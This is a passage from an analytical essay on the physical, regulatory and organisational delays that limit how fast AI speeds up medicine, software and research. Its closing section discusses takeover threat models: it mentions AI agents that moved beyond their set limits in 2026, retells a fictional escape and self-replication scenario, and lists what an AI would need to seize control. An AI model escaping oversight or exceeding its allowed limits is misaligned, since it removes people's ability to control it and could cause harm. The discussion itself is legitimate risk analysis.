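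Some institutional delays also matter less than they seem to. The Clay Institute's prize for the Riemann proof is at least two years away, but mathematicians can use the theorem in the meantime.

### What the three views predict for new medicines

Drug developers typically take about four years to get from choosing a target to having a drug ready for safety studies. If trials and approval take another seven, the total is 11 years. That would fall to 8.5 years if every project were as quick as rentosertib's, which took 18 months to reach the same point, and to seven if design were instant.

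If Yudkowsky is right, a strong enough system could shorten drug trials too. It would work out from existing data how each molecule behaves in the body, and nearly every drug it proposed would pass. Amodei expects that drugs will still need a few attempts in people, but he thinks they could work so well that each takes about a year from start to finish, with many in development at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think better designs would still have to go through slow trials, because societies won't allow companies to experiment on people much faster. They also expect that hospitals would then take years to change their habits.

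So far, AI-designed drugs fit the third prediction best. They fail the second phase of trials about as often as other drugs, and rentosertib's current trial will treat each patient for a year. But Yudkowsky and Amodei are describing far more capable systems, so the results for today's drugs can't rule out their predictions. A sharp rise in the share of AI-designed drugs that pass the second phase would be an early sign that they were right.

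Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, after much shorter testing than usual, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients.

But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. Covid was spreading so widely that researchers soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated volunteers with unvaccinated ones. Rentosertib's trial measures how fast patients' lungs get worse, which takes months to see however well the drug works. The approval of Covid vaccines shows that governments can remove a lot of delay when they consider a problem urgent, but they may not be able to do the same for slow diseases, or want to for every new drug.

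### More code without more use

Software should be one of the quickest fields to benefit, since it needs no laboratory and customers can download the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had just adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers using all three kinds of tool in the study: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

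| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for approval) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing a product. If writing code took up about a quarter of the work, doing it 17.3 times faster would give 1.3 times as many releases, by the partial speed-up rule. This estimate is rough because AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same job.

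Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI's output being a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Whitfill and Wu used for labour and computing power, at 0.25. For any value below 1, even unlimited free code would increase releases by only a finite amount. In a simple model with two inputs, a value of 0.5 gives exactly the partial speed-up rule, and 0.25 gives a tighter limit. If code accounted for half of the original work, unlimited code would double output at 0.5 but raise it by only 26 per cent at 0.25.

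They then checked whether people used the extra software. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by downloads and ratings, did not rise on any of the four marketplaces they studied. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data can't show which.

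People also have a limited number of hours to spend on apps, so better apps could improve their lives without increasing total use. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may help more. Still, if large gains in writing code have led to only small gains in released software, the gap should be even larger for now in fields with more physical work. The elasticity could rise as agents take over reviewing and testing, as they largely did in the Bun port.

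In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was essentially unchanged from a year earlier. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Respondents most often reported using agents at scale in IT (12 per cent) and least often in manufacturing (3 per cent).

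The profit figure counts organisations, not money, so it would stay the same if the gains at every successful company grew tenfold. Competition can also lead companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, which benefits customers but leaves profits unchanged. The survey is therefore good evidence that the benefits have not spread to many more companies, but weak evidence about the size of those benefits.

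### Wang's remaining gaps

Wang argued the opposite in a post on 22 November 2026, two days after the release of the Riemann proof. He wrote that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only know-how, experimentation and "plumbing", which seems to mean the technical work of connecting a model to the data and tools it needs.

Wang takes programming as his precedent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems on the AIME, which he considers more demanding than the everyday work of most engineers and business people. Raj reports that Wang attributes the advances in coding and cybersecurity over the next two years to closing other gaps, such as missing knowledge and context. "Lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", Wang writes in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse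 models trail rivals*.

Even if Wang is right about intelligence, closing the remaining gaps could be most of the work. If reasoning takes up a tenth of a project's time, making it instant speeds up the project by only 11 per cent. By Wang's account, the gaps took about two years to close even in programming, which was an unusually easy case because it had plenty of code to learn from and quick tests.

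Connecting models to an organisation's data and software will probably be the quickest problem to fix, because AI can help write much of the code needed. But a hospital also has to decide whether to give a model access to its patients' records, which is not a programming problem. Teaching models an organisation's know-how may take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations never write down much of what their staff know, so a model may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each company. Experiments are the hardest to speed up. Wang expects AI to greatly accelerate research in biology, weapons and economics, but in economics, testing a new tax can take years and affects everyone who pays it.

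So the gaps make up a small share of the work in mathematics, a moderate share in programming and most of it in medicine. Wang could reply that a superintelligence would find ways around them, and Amodei expects this to happen gradually, for example through laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. But researchers would have to compare each new method with the old one before relying on it, so the first few rounds of improvement would still run at the old speed.

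### What an actor that ignores the rules could skip

Most of these delays apply to people who want to do something useful and legal. A drug company waits for approval because it wants to sell its drug openly. A person or an AI system that didn't care about the law or about hurting people could skip the approval, the contracts and the consent forms.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts their points about slow adoption but objects to their using those points to play down AI's impact. The objection is strongest about harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so faster research alone wouldn't speed up either. That argument holds only if systems stay where people put them, but in 2026 some agents moved beyond those limits.

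At the end of *That Alien Message*, the senders of the pictures turn out to be slow-witted aliens running the human universe as a simulation. The humans trick the aliens into providing internet access, break into their computers, and use stolen money to pay someone to mix vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones, which build better ones again. Nobody approves any of this, but the humans still have to wait for laboratories to make the ingredients, a delivery service to bring them, and three generations of machines to be built.

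It takes three alien days, which is half a billion years for the humans, so they have about 60 billion days for each alien day. With that much time to think, nearly all the delay must come from physical steps and from waiting for the aliens to respond. The humans also have to design the machines correctly by simulation, without testing them. If the simulation were slightly wrong, they would need more attempts, and each one would give the aliens another chance to notice.

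Secrecy also causes delays. Somebody hiding a project can't advertise for staff, and may have to buy materials in small amounts to avoid attention. Somebody who skips a trial also doesn't find out whether the design works. That uncertainty is less of a problem for an attacker, because a medicine has to help most patients and harm very few, while an attack may need to succeed only once.

Taking over physical production would be slower. The economist Noah Smith bets in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that today's AI could take control of the Earth if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and an automated supply chain for making AI. The first is mainly a software problem. The other two would require building a vast number of new machines and factories, which would take time even if an AI ignored the law.

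Harm that stays inside computers has almost no physical delay. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, to which automated trading may have contributed, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. Regulators then introduced new limits, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. These halts restore the delay that automation removed, to give people time to work out what is happening.
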